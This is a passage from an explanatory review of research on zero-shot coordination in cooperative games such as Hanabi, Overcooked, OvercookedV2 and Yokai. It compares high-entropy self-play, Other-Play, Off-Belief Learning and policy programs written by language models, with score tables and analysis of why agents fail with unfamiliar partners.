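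The formula also shows how a convention starts. In the three-action game from the first section, players score 2 if both pick the first action or both pick the second, −2 if they pick one each, and 1 if either picks the third. Suppose one player picks the first action ten percentage points more often than the second. The first action is then worth 0.4 points more to the partner than the second, so the partner favors it too. If α is 0.8, the partner favors it by about 13 percentage points, the first player responds by favoring it even more, and the pair drifts into a convention. If α is 1.4, the partner favors it by only about 8 percentage points, and the imbalance dies away. The formula gives a tipping point of about 1.1, and in Forkel and colleagues' experiments with this game, agents stopped forming conventions somewhere between 1.0 and 1.2.

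### Why only one solution is left

Forkel and colleagues proved that any cooperative game with a finite number of states, actions and turns has a threshold for the entropy coefficient. Idealised training with a coefficient above that threshold ends at the same policy wherever it starts, and that policy respects every symmetry of the game.

The proof starts with a very large entropy coefficient. Rewards then hardly matter, and training can come to rest only at the policy that chooses completely at random. As the coefficient decreases, this resting point moves, but at first it does not split in two and no others appear.

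The policy is symmetric because training has only one resting point. Swapping red and blue leaves Hanabi unchanged, so swapping them in a resting policy produces another resting policy. If there is only one, the swap must leave it unchanged. Such a policy cannot use "red" for a message that it would not also send with "blue". A high entropy coefficient achieves this without the list of symmetries that Other-Play needs.

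The theorem assumes a tabular policy, which stores a separate adjustable number for each action after every possible history of what a player has seen and done. Hanabi has far too many histories for such a table, so real agents use a neural network, where changing the response to one history also changes the response to others.

The theorem also assumes that training follows the exact gradient, the direction of steepest improvement, in infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the paper also covered ordinary-sized steps and noisy gradient estimates. Forkel and colleagues withdrew that part after finding a mistake in the proof, though they still believe the result is true. Even the withdrawn part required estimates that are right on average, and PPO's usually are not. The theorem therefore gives a good reason to try high coefficients but does not guarantee that they will work for a real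 agent.

PPO's entropy bonus rewards randomness only in the current decision. The theorem fails for some other algorithms, which count all future randomness as part of the reward. Forkel and colleagues show this by adding a second round to the three-action game. Players reach it only by scoring 2, and its ten choices don't affect the score. When future randomness is rewarded, reaching this round earns an extra bonus, so raising the coefficient increases an agent's incentive to settle on a convention.

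### Taking only the most probable action

A policy above the threshold can be too random to play well. At the tipping point in the three-action game, agents pick the third action only 45% of the time and average about 0.70 points, whereas always picking it would earn 1 point.

Forkel and colleagues therefore have the agent always take the action with the highest probability after training, which they call "greedification". According to the formula, this is also the action with the highest Q, so an agent can play badly during training and still have learned which action is best. In the three-action game, greedification raises the agent's score from 0.70 points to 1.

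The weakness is that Q is calculated as if the partner were still playing randomly. In another of Forkel and colleagues' examples, two players score 3 if both pick the first action or both pick the second, 2 if both pick the third, and nothing otherwise. Strangers do best by both picking the third. But with a high coefficient, the first two actions tie for the highest probability. Players who choose between them at random match half the time and average 1.5.

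### The cat and the dog

The Cat-Dog game comes from *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021), and Gessler and colleagues contrasted it with their Button Game. In Forkel and colleagues' version, Alice sees a cat or a dog and has four options. She can signal "on" with a light, signal "off", give up 3 points to show Bob the animal, or end the game and gain 1 point. If the game continues, Bob can guess the animal or decline to guess. He gains 10 points if he guesses right, loses 10 if he guesses wrong, and gains 1 if he declines.

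| What the pair does | Score |
|---|---|
| Uses the light, with the same code | 10 |
| Uses the light, with opposite codes | −10 |
| Alice reveals the animal and Bob guesses it | 7 |
| Alice ends the game | 1 |

Ordinary self-play settles on one of the two codes, so agents paired from separate training runs score 10 half the time and −10 the other half, for an average of 0. With the entropy coefficient α between 8.1 and 8.5, every run learned to reveal the animal, so agents from separate runs scored 7 together. Just below that range, Alice still preferred to reveal the animal, but Bob continued to interpret the light by a convention specific to his own run.

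Forkel and colleagues then raised the penalty for revealing to 8 points. Revealing then earned 2 points, still the best strangers can do, but agents trained with an entropy coefficient above the threshold ended the game for 1 point instead.

The formula shows why. When α is 8.3, Bob names the animal correctly only about 70% of the time during training, even if he has seen it. He gets it wrong 6% of the time and otherwise declines to guess, so his turn earns about 6.6 points on average. That is enough to justify losing 3 points, but not 8. Alice therefore learns to rank ending the game first, and greedification keeps that ranking.

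Lowering the coefficient does not help. By the same formula, giving up 8 points to reveal the animal is worthwhile only if α is below about 4, but the players develop a code for the light whenever α is below about 8, regardless of how many points revealing the animal loses. So no value of α produces agents that reveal the animal and have no private code.

### The scores in Hanabi

For Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues used agents with a memory of earlier moves and trained them for 10 billion steps. They picked 0.05 as the best entropy coefficient for two players, then trained four new agents with it so that lucky runs in the first batch could not inflate the result. In the cross-play games, every player on a team came from a different training run, even in teams of five.

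| Players | α | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 24.76 | 3.57 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 24.09 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With five players, the higher coefficient still left a gap of about 2 points between self-play and cross-play scores. A different network, whose memory receives only information that all players share, reduced the gap to 0.14 points (23.73 in self-play and 23.59 in cross-play).

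In the two-player game, the higher coefficient lowered the self-play score by 0.03 points and raised the cross-play score by 9 points. A researcher who chose settings by self-play score alone would have picked 0.01 and trained agents that fail with unfamiliar partners. This probably helps explain why IPPO did so badly at cross-play in earlier studies.

Entropy is not the only setting that matters. PPO has another, λ, which controls how it estimates whether an action went well. Near 1, the estimate depends mostly on the rewards that actually followed. Near 0, it depends mostly on the network's own forecasts. These are two-player cross-play scores:

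| λ | α = 0.01 | α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.58 | 7.94 |
| 0.8 | 14.36 | 16.18 |
| 0.9 | 22.78 | 24.48 |
| 1.0 | 23.14 | 14.96 |

Self-play scores were above 23.5 in every case except the bottom right, where the agents scored 14.96 with their own copies too. Forkel and colleagues suggest that inaccurate forecasts can make one of two equally good choices look better and so lead the agent to adopt a convention. A high coefficient doesn't prevent this if λ is too low. Even the low coefficient left almost no gap when λ was 1.0.

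The agents that scored 22.78 had the same coefficient and the same λ as those that scored 15.45, which also weakens the main comparison. Each score comes from only four runs, and at a low coefficient, whether four runs end up with similar conventions is partly luck. The true benefit of raising α from 0.01 to 0.05 could therefore be much smaller than 9 points. The result at 0.05 is more reliable, since two separate sets of runs scored 24.45 and 24.48.

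Two teams could use different coefficients, because agents cooperated almost perfectly if both values were high and close together. The type of network made more difference. Agents without memory needed much higher coefficients to become compatible. Forkel and colleagues think this is because such an agent can use only its last observation, so it has to convey more with each hint.

### Overcooked, Yokai and other games

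In Overcooked, Forkel and colleagues tried entropy coefficients up to 0.50, with at least 16 runs for each value. As the coefficient rose, cross-play scores caught up with self-play scores. With greedification, scores sometimes kept improving up to 0.50. Without it, both scores fell at high coefficients because the agents made too many random moves.

It is less clear why the randomness helped here. A random agent drops onions in odd places and gets in its partner's way, so it also trains in more states. Gessler and colleagues had already removed much of the Overcooked gap by starting self-play from a wider range of states. Forkel and colleagues did not test whether their agents improved because they lost arbitrary habits or because they trained in more states.

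The method failed in Yokai, another cooperative card game. The gap closed only when the coefficient was so high that the agents could no longer learn to play. But smaller increases still help. In Chirra and colleagues' results for an easier version of the game, ordinary and high-entropy IPPO agents both scored 7.5 in self-play, but in cross-play the ordinary agents scored 1.6 and the high-entropy agents scored 4.1.

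Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tested high-entropy IPPO in three more games. In the simplest, two players have to pick the same card out of five. Agents from different training runs never did better than chance, even with a coefficient of 100,000. This was unavoidable, because the players could not see each other's choices and nothing made one card stand out. The paper's own agents matched 82% of the time, but they also received a map of what their partner was paying attention to. In such a game, strangers need some way to reach agreement while they play, because removing arbitrary conventions is not enough.

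Results in the other two games were mixed. In a foraging game where two players must collect each apple together, a higher coefficient improved both self-play and cross-play scores but left a small gap between them. In a kitchen game where only one player can see the recipe, a higher coefficient raised the cross-play score from 104 to 125, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Off-Belief Learning

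Before 2025, the strongest cross-play scores in Hanabi came from Off-Belief Learning and its variants. An agent trained this way interprets all earlier moves as if a fixed reference player had made them, but expects all later moves to come from the policy it is learning. The first reference player moves at random, so its hints have no hidden meaning and the agent learns to use only their literal content. Training then repeats with each new policy as the next reference player, which adds one layer of inference at a time.

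Hu and colleagues proved that for a given reference player and a fixed amount of randomness, this procedure has only one possible result. In Hanabi, the first level scored 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play, so two players can get almost 21 points without any conventions. By the fourth level, the scores were 24.10 and 23.76. Forkel and colleagues built their own version on IPPO and trained six levels, which raised the cross-play score to 24.30. High-entropy IPPO did slightly better, and one two-player run needed a little over 40 hours on one graphics processor, compared with more than 240 for the six levels.

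Off-Belief Learning trains an agent as if its partner will play competently from the next move on, so in the Cat-Dog game the agent should choose to reveal the animal even if doing so loses 8 points. With high-entropy training, the agent instead learns to play with a partner who often blunders.

### Two bots with human conventions

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built substitutes for human Hanabi partners from 101,096 two-player games on hanab.live. The players followed the H-group conventions, a written collection of techniques that people learn and combine.

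Dizdarević and colleagues first trained clones to imitate the human players. The clones lost all their lives in 11% to 18% of games with copies of themselves. The researchers then improved them through self-play with IPPO, adding a penalty for departing from the clone's choices. The finished bots almost never scored zero, and their most probable move matched the human's 63% of the time in unseen games. The researchers keep the bots private so that nobody can train an agent with them, and they acknowledge that the bots still need testing with real people.

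In the first results, an IPPO agent without memory averaged 10.16 points with the bots, Fictitious Co-Play averaged 14.01, and Other-Play averaged 13.91. An agent trained with a clone of human players, made from a small public set of games, scored 19.41. Off-Belief Learning scored highest, at 21.04, although it used no human games.

Chirra and colleagues later tested Forkel and colleagues' agents with the same kind of bots. They also tested the agents with Will-Hanabi, a bot written by the Hanabi community and set to follow the simplest level of the H-group conventions.

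| Agent | With other seeds | With bots trained on human games | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IPPO | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| High-entropy IPPO | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning, original version | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-Belief Learning, IPPO version | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |

High-entropy IPPO has the best score with partners from other seeds and the worst with the bots trained on human games. It scored lower than ordinary IPPO with these bots, which could be due to chance because the ordinary agents' scores varied a lot between runs, but there is no sign that the higher coefficient helped. The high-entropy agents also had very similar scores to one another, as one would expect if they had all learned much the same strategy and it did not suit human conventions.

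As with Other-Play, many codes respect the symmetries by treating the colours alike, and training settles on one of them for reasons unrelated to human players. People on hanab.live learned their conventions from a shared document, and neither an agent nor a person who had never read it could work out its contents from the rules of Hanabi. The scores of roughly 4 to 6 with the Will-Hanabi bot, which averages 21.05 with a copy of itself, therefore partly measure whether an agent knows those conventions, and none of these agents had a chance to learn them.

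The original version of Off-Belief Learning did well with the bots trained on human games, so knowledge of the conventions can't be the whole explanation. The method starts from the literal meaning of hints, which may lead to play that people's conventions also build on. But the IPPO version did almost 5 points worse with those bots, even though its cross-play score was higher. The two versions differ in their learning algorithm and number of levels, and Chirra and colleagues did not test which difference mattered.

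### What is left of the claim about vanilla deep RL

Forkel and colleagues' result disproves the general claim that standard self-play cannot produce agents that cooperate with strangers. In Hanabi, agents trained with ordinary IPPO can cooperate almost perfectly with strangers if those strangers come from other runs of the same method. In *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026) see such near-perfect scores as one reason Hanabi is no longer enough to measure progress.

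The claim still holds if "vanilla" has the narrower meaning of a standard algorithm with its usual settings. A coefficient of 0.05 adds no new component to the algorithm, but Forkel and colleagues found that value by measuring cross-play. People who train agents only for self-play have no reason to measure it. The claim also holds for partners with human conventions, because raising the coefficient did not clearly improve results with them.

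The result also makes earlier comparisons harder to interpret, because some of a new method's lead over IPPO in cross-play may come from a badly chosen coefficient for IPPO. The large gaps that Kang and colleagues reported for IPPO in Overcooked may be an example. Forkel and colleagues recommend trying a far wider range of coefficients and measuring both self-play and cross-play for each.

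## Kitchens with hidden recipes, and the card game Yokai, 2025 to 2026

Practice in more states helped agents a lot in the original Overcooked kitchens, so Gessler and colleagues designed a new version of the game, OvercookedV2, in which such practice should not be enough.

### Why the original kitchens need little communication

In the original game, the players start in fixed places, and the same moves always have the same results. A pair that trained together could therefore play perfectly from a memorised list of moves for all 400 steps. Neither player would need to look at the kitchen, so hiding part of it would make no difference.

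Strangers have no such list, but in the original game they can both see every onion and pot. Each player's only private information is what it plans to do next.

Limiting what agents can see does little to make communication necessary. Gessler and colleagues trained agents in the five original kitchens with random starting positions and a view of only two squares in each direction. In self-play, these agents did at least as well as earlier agents that could see everything. Communication is necessary only when one player knows something that the other needs and can't find out alone.

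### What OvercookedV2 changes

The new kitchens combine several changes:

- Players see only the squares within two squares of them, and they start in random places.
- There are two possible recipes, each needing three of the same ingredient. The game picks one at random and picks again after each correct delivery.
- A display shows the current recipe, but only one of the players can see it.
- A correct dish earns 20 points, and a wrong one loses 20.

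Without a penalty for wrong dishes, a player who could reach everything might ignore its partner and alternate between the two dishes. Gessler and colleagues expected this strategy to earn nothing on average once wrong dishes cost points. If the recipe changes only after a correct delivery, though, the dish after a wrong one is always right, so the strategy would average about 7 points a dish. That is still far less than the 20 that a well-informed player would earn.

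### Three ways to share a recipe

There are three kinds of kitchen, each with a simple and a harder version. To see how the kinds differ, suppose the recipe is three onions but could have been three pieces of broccoli, and the pair has time to deliver eight dishes.

The Grounded Coordination kitchens extend the Cat-Dog game to a whole game of cooking. The player who sees the recipe can press a button that shows it to the cook. Chirra and colleagues report that each press loses 5 points, so revealing all eight recipes would leave the pair with 120 points out of 160. The informed player can also signal without losing points, for example by putting an ingredient on a counter. Self-play favours this signal because a pair that trained together can agree on what it means and keep all 160 points. But a stranger may read it the opposite way and cook the wrong recipe.

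The Test-Time Protocol Formation kitchens have no button, but the players can see whether each delivery was correct. For example, the informed player might put an onion on the counter, and the cook might take it to mean broccoli and lose 20 points. If the cook then reads the signal differently and the informed player keeps using it, the other seven dishes can all be right, for a total of 120. If neither player changes, all eight dishes are wrong and the score is −160. No fixed code works with every stranger, so the players have to agree on a code during the game.

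The Demo Cook kitchens have no button and no signal for correct deliveries, but the player who knows the recipe can put an ingredient in a shared pot. Its partner sees an onion go in and adds two more. The players don't need to agree beforehand on what the onion means, because adding it is already a step in making the soup.

### The scores

Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents with each method and ran 500 games with every pairing. All the agents had a memory of earlier steps, so they could in principle remember a recipe or learn a partner's code. Each cell gives the self-play score, then the cross-play score.

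| Kitchen | Self-play | State augmentation | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 121 / −9 | 86 / 6 |
| Test-Time Simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
| Test-Time Wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 175 / −11 | 95 / 23 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |
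| Demo Cook Wide | 195 / 40 | 192 / 60 | 162 / 62 | 45 / 13 |

The self-play agents learned the game, scoring between 145 and 195 when paired with copies of themselves. With partners from other seeds, they averaged below zero in four of the six kitchens, which is worse than they would have scored by standing still.

If half the pairs shared a code and half had opposite codes, one might expect an average score of about zero. The scores are probably lower because the recipe stays the same until someone delivers the right dish, so a cook that misreads the signal can repeat the same mistake for the rest of the game. Recordings of the games fit this explanation. Self-play agents often signaled by putting an ingredient on the middle counter, and with an unfamiliar partner they either stopped working or kept delivering the wrong dish.

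### Where more practice helps

State augmentation made the largest difference in Demo Cook Simple, where it raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112 without improving the self-play score. In Test-Time Simple, it raised the cross-play score only from −81 to −55, and the gap between self-play and cross-play stayed at about 220 points. Scores varied so much from pair to pair that the smaller improvement could easily be due to chance.

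The difference probably arises because agents have to learn different things about their partners' actions. In Demo Cook, an onion in the pot means onion soup whoever put it there. An agent may miss this if it has seen its own copy add onions in only one way, just as Bob in the Button Game understood only two of the bulbs. Starting from more states gives it more examples of the same rule. In the Test-Time kitchens, an onion on the counter can mean either recipe, and an agent that practises only with its own copy never meets a partner who uses the onion to mean the other one.

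This explanation doesn't account for the small gain in Demo Cook Wide, where state augmentation raised the cross-play score from 40 to 60 even though the meaning of an ingredient in the pot is just as clear. In Test-Time Wide, some of the improvement may come from agents being worse at the game. Their self-play score fell from 194 to 137, and agents that deliver fewer dishes also deliver fewer wrong ones.

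Still, the Grounded Coordination and Test-Time results are good evidence that incompatible conventions cause failures even after agents train on a wider range of states. The standard and augmented agents had the same network, PPO settings and amount of training. In the recordings, the agents use arbitrary signals, which an unfamiliar partner would misread because of how the kitchens are designed.

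Gessler and colleagues also say that even exhaustive state coverage is not enough, but their experiment didn't test this, because the store held only a sample of positions. Stored positions also leave out what the players remember, so an agent that starts in the middle of a game has a blank memory and gets no practice at continuing after a particular exchange of signals. More complete coverage might therefore help somewhat, but an agent still couldn't learn from it which of two equally good codes a stranger uses.

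The training settings may also have widened the gaps. The self-play and augmented agents had an entropy coefficient of 0.01 in these kitchens and 0.04 in the original ones. But a higher coefficient did not clearly help in Benintendi and colleagues' kitchen game, which also has a hidden recipe.

### Why Other-Play and varied partners did not solve it

Other-Play raised the average cross-play score in every kitchen, but never above 62. Gessler and colleagues used it to relabel the two recipe ingredients separately for each player. This cannot remove every code, because some rules treat onions and broccoli alike and so work under any relabelling. Two examples are "put the ingredient we need on the counter" and "put the ingredient we don't need on the counter". Players who follow opposite rules will cook the wrong dish every time.

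In the Test-Time kitchens, Other-Play scored −3 and −11 in cross-play, which is better than self-play but no better than delivering nothing. Its agents may have scored higher only because they made fewer confident mistakes.

Fictitious Co-Play was the only method with a positive cross-play score in all six kitchens. In Grounded Coordination Simple, its gap was small and it scored 46, the highest of the four methods but only a little over two correct dishes. In Demo Cook Simple, it scored almost nothing even when paired with a copy of itself.

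Part of the problem may be the small partner pool, and Gessler and colleagues suggest that a larger one might help. They used 24 partners (eight self-play agents, each saved at three stages of training), while Strouse and colleagues had used 96. They also point out that a Fictitious Co-Play agent never trains with a copy of itself, so its partner is unfamiliar even in self-play.

Chirra and colleagues later added scores for two other methods that use varied partners. GAMMA never scored above 17 in cross-play. Maximum entropy training scored 83 in Grounded Coordination Ring, far more than any of the four methods in the table, but no more than 11 in the other kitchens. Neither method did much better in self-play, so most of these low scores came from agents failing to learn the game rather than from incompatible conventions.

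Gessler and colleagues expected Off-Belief Learning to do well in the Grounded Coordination kitchens by learning to use the button, but they didn't test it. They thought it would struggle in the Test-Time kitchens, where no signal has a fixed meaning. By late 2026, Chirra and colleagues still considered OvercookedV2 unsolved by existing training methods, although programs written by language models scored much higher.

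### The rules of Yokai

In Yokai, players also depend on what their partners know, but the information is spread across the cards on the table. In the version Ruhdorfer and colleagues use for most of their tests, two players start with nine face-down cards in a square, three in each of three colours. Without talking, they have to move the cards so that each colour forms one connected group.

On each turn, a player does the following:

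1. Look privately at two cards.
2. Move one card. Every card must stay connected to the rest along at least one side.
3. Turn over a hint card, or place a hint that is already face up on one of the nine cards.

A hint shows one or two colours and suggests that the card beneath it is one of them. It can be false, unlike a hint in Hanabi. Once a hint is on a card, nobody can look at or move that card again.

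The game ends after the players have used all four hints, or earlier if a player chooses to end it at the start of a turn. If the colours are not grouped at that point, the team loses. If they are, the score is

5 × hints still face down + 2 × hints turned over but not placed + correct hints − wrong hints

Using all four hints correctly takes eight turns and earns 4 points. If the players turn over three hints, place them correctly and stop after six turns, they earn 5 + 3 = 8 points. Stopping two turns early doubles the score, but the player who stops has to be fairly sure about cards it may never have seen.

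### What Yokai players have to infer

Suppose Alice knows that one card is blue. Bob looks at that card and another one, then puts the two together. Alice can infer that the other card is also blue, even though she hasn't seen it.

The next step also depends on what Bob understood. Alice looks at cards 1 and 2, finds that both are blue and puts them together. Later, Bob looks at cards 2 and 3 and moves card 3 next to the pair. If Alice trusts that Bob understood her earlier move, she can conclude that card 3, which she has never seen, is blue. She can also conclude that Bob knows where all the blue cards are, even though he has never looked at card 1.

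This reasoning works only if both players put matching cards together for the same reasons. A stranger might move a card just to get it out of the way. Agents can also develop arbitrary habits, such as putting the first colour they find in the top left corner.

### Yokai scores with new partners

Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained 12 agents with each method. To separate coordination from memory, they kept showing each agent the colours of the cards it had already looked at. "Early wins" are games that a player ended early with all the cards grouped by colour.

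| Method | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Early wins in self-play | Early wins in cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 7.5 | 1.6 | 89% | 18% |
| High-entropy IPPO | 7.5 | 4.1 | 95% | 50% |
| Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 | 84% | 63% |
| Off-Belief Learning, fourth level | 4.5 | 2.8 | 77% | 53% |

In self-play, ordinary IPPO agents ended 89% of games early and were right 92% of the time. In cross-play, with unfamiliar partners, they ended only 35% of games early and were right half the time. They scored 1.6 points, well below the 4 that a cautious pair could earn by grouping the cards, using every hint correctly and never stopping early.

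Other-Play has the highest cross-play score in Yokai, but its lead is within the margin of error. In Hanabi, high-entropy IPPO did better.

### Conventions about places

For Other-Play, Ruhdorfer and colleagues relabelled the colours and rotated the board differently for each player. Rotating only the board gave a cross-play score of 4.8, the same as doing both, while relabelling only the colours gave 2.1. Agents trained with colour relabelling alone scored 7.6 in self-play, so they had learned the game well but apparently relied on conventions about where to put the cards.

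However, rotating the board also lets agents practise with cards in more positions, so some of the improvement could come from better state coverage. Nobody has repeated Gessler and colleagues' state augmentation experiment in Yokai. Ruhdorfer and colleagues could read the cards' colours from the agents' internal activity less accurately in cross-play than in self-play. The agents seem to lose track of the cards when they play with an unfamiliar partner, but either unfamiliar states or the partner's unfamiliar habits could cause that. Yokai is therefore weaker evidence than OvercookedV2 that conventions remain a problem after agents have practised in more states.

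### The human score and larger games

As a rough comparison, Ruhdorfer and colleagues had five people play 25 two-player games. The players averaged 5.7 points, won early in 65% of games, and never ended a game early by mistake. They had to remember the cards themselves, while the agents had a memory aid. Without that aid, Other-Play agents scored 0.0 even in self-play, and a network with a stronger memory raised this only to 0.3.

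Each human pair played a practice round and then five games together, which gave them time to learn each other's habits. Their score is therefore not a pure test of cooperation with strangers. Ruhdorfer and colleagues include it only as an illustration because the sample is so small.

With three players, IPPO's score fell from 7.8 in self-play to 0.2 in cross-play. High-entropy IPPO scored 0.9 in both, but only because its agents ended every game immediately. Nine cards in three colours can be arranged in 1,680 ways in the starting square, and 60 of those arrangements already have the colours grouped. Ending immediately therefore wins one game in 28. Such a win is worth 25 points with three players, so the average score is 0.9.

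## Policies written as code by language models, 2026

No training method came close to solving OvercookedV2 or Yokai with unfamiliar partners, but Chirra and colleagues showed in November 2026 that such partners can do better. They had large language models write ordinary computer programs that play the games. Programs from separate runs often scored almost as much together as with their own copies.

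### How a model writes a player

A language model had already written decision trees for the five original kitchens in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). Chirra and colleagues used standard coding tools, such as Codex and Claude Code, and the process works like this:

1. The model receives the rules, a description of what each player can see and do, and a template. It can't read the game's source code or go online.
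2. It writes a program for each player. The program can use only what that player sees and its own memory.
3. It tests the program against itself, looks at the scores and makes changes, for up to two hours.
4. It submits the version it expects to do best with strangers. The program then plays without any help from the model.

The instructions tell the model to aim for a high score with independently written partners, although it cannot measure that score. They also tell it to avoid conventions that work only with its own copy.

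Each model wrote six programs per game, each in a new session with a reworded prompt and no access to the others. The official tests gave only self-play scores, but a model could also write its own test partners. Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, did this in the Test-Time Simple kitchen and found that some partners couldn't interpret its program's signal. The model then changed the program to try another signal whenever the pot stayed empty or the wrong ingredient went in.

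### Cross-play in the kitchens and Yokai

These are the cross-play scores in the six kitchens with hidden recipes. The first column of scores gives the best result from any of the trained agents that Chirra and colleagues used for comparison.

| Kitchen | Best trained agents | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 46 | 129 | 130 | 137 | 134 |
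| Grounded Coordination Ring | 83 | 133 | 130 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-Time Simple | 7 | 155 | 168 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-Time Wide | 23 | 202 | 120 | 177 | 218 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 112 | 174 | 197 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 62 | 162 | 193 | 211 | 203 |

Ordinary self-play agents lost an average of 188 points across the six kitchens when they changed partners, while the programs written by Astra and Fable lost about 9. Every pairing of programs by different models also beat the best trained agents in the table. The comparison leaves out the joint-attention method that Benintendi and colleagues published in October, which also improved coordination with unknown partners in OvercookedV2.

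The programs show how agents can work with unfamiliar partners in these kitchens. In Grounded Coordination Simple, one of Astra's programs presses the recipe button when a new soup is due or when the cook adds the wrong ingredient. Pressing the button loses points, which may be why Astra's programs scored 138 when paired with copies of themselves, compared with 154 for self-play agents.

In the Test-Time kitchens, players have to agree on a code during the game. One of Fable's programs, playing the cook, starts with 17 possible explanations of its partner's signals, including that they mean nothing, and updates the probability of each explanation as deliveries succeed or fail. One of Astra's programs sends the signals. It records which ingredient the cook added after each signal and reuses the signals that worked.

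Weaker models did much worse. In cross-play, programs written by GPT-5.6 Luna scored 8 and 4 in the two Test-Time kitchens, and they did poorly there even when paired with copies of themselves.

Chirra and colleagues also designed two kitchens, Block Grid and Pipeline Cook, with less obvious coordination problems. Each table cell gives the self-play score, then the cross-play score.

| Player | Block Grid | Pipeline Cook |
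|---|---|---|
| IPPO self-play | 90 / 31 | 80 / 36 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 51 / 45 | 64 / 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67 / 69 | 77 / 73 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74 / 66 | 81 / 77 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 76 / 64 | 80 / 75 |

In Block Grid, the IPPO agents scored higher than every model's programs in self-play but lowest in cross-play, so the programs' advantage with unfamiliar partners doesn't come from being better at making soup.

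In nine-card Yokai, Astra's programs scored 7.3 in cross-play and Fable's scored 7.0, compared with 4.8 for Other-Play. Without the memory aid, they scored 6.5 and 6.9, above the human average of 5.7. The comparison with people is unfair because a program can store every colour it has seen. In a 16-card version, where IPPO scored nothing even in self-play, both models' programs scored 8.0 in cross-play.

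### Hanabi and the hybrid method

Programs were weaker in Hanabi. Chirra and colleagues suggest that rules for tracking what everyone knows over a long game are hard to write. They also gave the models a written guide to the simplest level of the H-group conventions and tested the programs with the two kinds of bot that play by human conventions.

| Player | Self-play | Cross-play | With bots trained on human games | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
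|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-entropy IPPO | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Fable's programs, no guide | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Fable's programs, with the guide | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Astra's programs, with the guide | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Hybrid based on Fable's programs | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |
| Hybrid based on Astra's programs | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

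The hybrids are neural networks that learn from self-play and from a program at the same time. Training uses high-entropy IPPO and reduces

loss = self-play loss + 0.2 × average of −log( probability the network gives to the program's move )

The second part is the behaviour cloning loss, except that the network imitates the program instead of a person. This pulls the network towards the program's conventions, while self-play teaches the network to use them well. The hybrids nearly matched the best trained agents in self-play and cross-play, and they scored higher with the Will-Hanabi bot than the 21.05 the bot scores with a copy of itself.

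They also learned the finesse, in which one hint gets two players to play a card each. In three-player games, ordinary IPPO agents never gave the hint that starts one. Astra's programs with the guide completed 32% of the finesses available to them, hybrids based on those programs completed 45%, and the Will-Hanabi bot completed 48%.

The hybrid differs from high-entropy IPPO mainly in the added loss, yet it scores about 17 points higher with the Will-Hanabi bot. A standard network and algorithm can therefore learn to play by human conventions and still do well in self-play.

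### The same models with a different goal

Programs and trained agents differ in almost every way, so comparing them can't show why self-play agents fail. Chirra and colleagues ran a more informative experiment in the six hidden-recipe kitchens. They kept the model, tools and time limit the same, but changed the goal from playing well with unfamiliar partners to "Maximize only the expected self-play episode return."

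When the goal was to play well with copies of the same program, stronger models wrote programs that scored higher in self-play, but the gap between self-play and cross-play scores also grew. Stronger models also wrote programs with higher cross-play scores when the goal was to play well with unfamiliar partners.

This suggests that the training objective is a major cause of the failures. In the Grounded Coordination kitchens, a private code scores higher in self-play than pressing the button, so a model told to maximise its self-play score should use one, and a stronger model is more likely to find one that works. Ordinary self-play training has the same objective, so making it more effective could widen the gap.

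The experiment also makes lack of practice a less likely explanation. A neural network may find the way to the pot only from squares it has often visited, but a program that calculates the route can do so from any square. Programs can still contain mistakes that appear only in untested situations. But the same models wrote the programs under both goals, and there is no obvious reason why the self-play goal would produce many more such mistakes.

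Chirra and colleagues changed more than the goal, however. For the self-play goal, they submitted the version with the highest measured self-play score, but for the goal of playing well with strangers, they let the model choose. Selecting by self-play score favours specialised programs even if the model wrote the same candidates for both goals. Only the instructions for playing with strangers included the warning about private conventions. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of the goal, the warning and the selection method.

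These kitchens were also designed to encourage private codes, so the result is weaker evidence about the original Overcooked kitchens, where practice in more states closed much of the gap.

The self-play objective may well be the main cause of failure in these kitchens, but researchers cannot simply replace it with the goal of playing well with strangers. PPO learns from the scores of its training games, and those scores do not measure how well it would play with a partner it has never met. A language model can fill this gap by judging what other programmers would probably do, but a network that starts from random numbers has no basis for that judgement. Other-Play and pools of varied partners are attempts to supply a substitute.

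### Older models failed with the right goal

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found that asking a model to coordinate with unfamiliar partners was not enough. They tested five models from the time of GPT-5.2 on small coordination games and explicitly asked them for high cross-play scores. Each model wrote its program in one step, without testing it.

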